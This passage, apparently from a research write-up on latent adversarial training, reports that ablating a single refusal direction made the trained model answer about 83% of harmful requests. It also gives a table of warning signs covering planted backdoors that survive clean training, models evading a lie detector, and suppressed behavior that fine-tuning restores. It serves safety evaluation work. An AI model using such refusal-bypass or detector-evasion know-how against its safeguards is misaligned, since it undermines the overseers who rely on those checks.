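When Abbas and colleagues removed the same direction from all three models, the LAT model refused most often, although some of the differences are small. The LAT model's direction did more damage than the original model's in every case. They conclude that LAT makes a model more vulnerable to an attack based on its own refusal direction. The comparison with the embedding version supports this, but the 95% confidence intervals for the LAT model (13.7% to 20.1%) and the original (16.9% to 23.9%) overlap.

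Removing a single direction made the LAT model stop refusing about 83% of harmful requests, which is the more important result for judging whether LAT eliminated the behavior. LAT changed how the model represented refusal but seems to have left much of its tendency to answer harmful requests intact. Yu and colleagues' result for targeted LAT on Llama 3 also suggests this. This kind of attack requires access to the model's activations, so a developer who keeps the model private may consider suppression good enough. Abbas and colleagues tested only one small model and one layer setting for LAT, and their confidence intervals do not account for differences between training runs.

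### Warning signs

| Warning sign | What it suggests | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Good results only on the attack used in training | The model learned to resist that attack and little else | Test whole types of attack that played no part in training or tuning |
| A planted backdoor gets stronger during training on clean data, as in some of Casper and colleagues' runs | The training is reinforcing the backdoor | Stop and try other settings on copies with different planted backdoors |
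| Random perturbations work as well as LAT | The search for damaging perturbations adds nothing | Check whether the attack raises the loss and reaches its bound |
| Harmful answers become rarer while refusals of harmless requests rise | The model has become more reluctant to answer in general | Compare methods at the same rate of harmless refusals |
| Adding the trigger still lowers the safety score | Part of the backdoor remains, or the trigger text itself affects the grader | Add the same text to prompts for a clean model |
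| Some training runs succeed and others fail | The outcome depends on chance | Run more seeds and report the worst result |
| A few steps of harmless fine-tuning restore the behavior | Training only suppressed it | Retrain on half of the target behaviors and test the other half |
| A recovery test also produces the behavior in a clean model | The test is teaching the behavior | Use fewer examples, or examples less closely related to the test |
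| The model passes a lie detector but fails on new kinds of lie | It may have learned to avoid the detector, or the detector may not cover those lies | Use facts the model knows and a detector kept out of training |
| Removing one direction restores harmful answers | The ability remains behind the refusal | Describe the result as suppression and test whether prompts can have the same effect |
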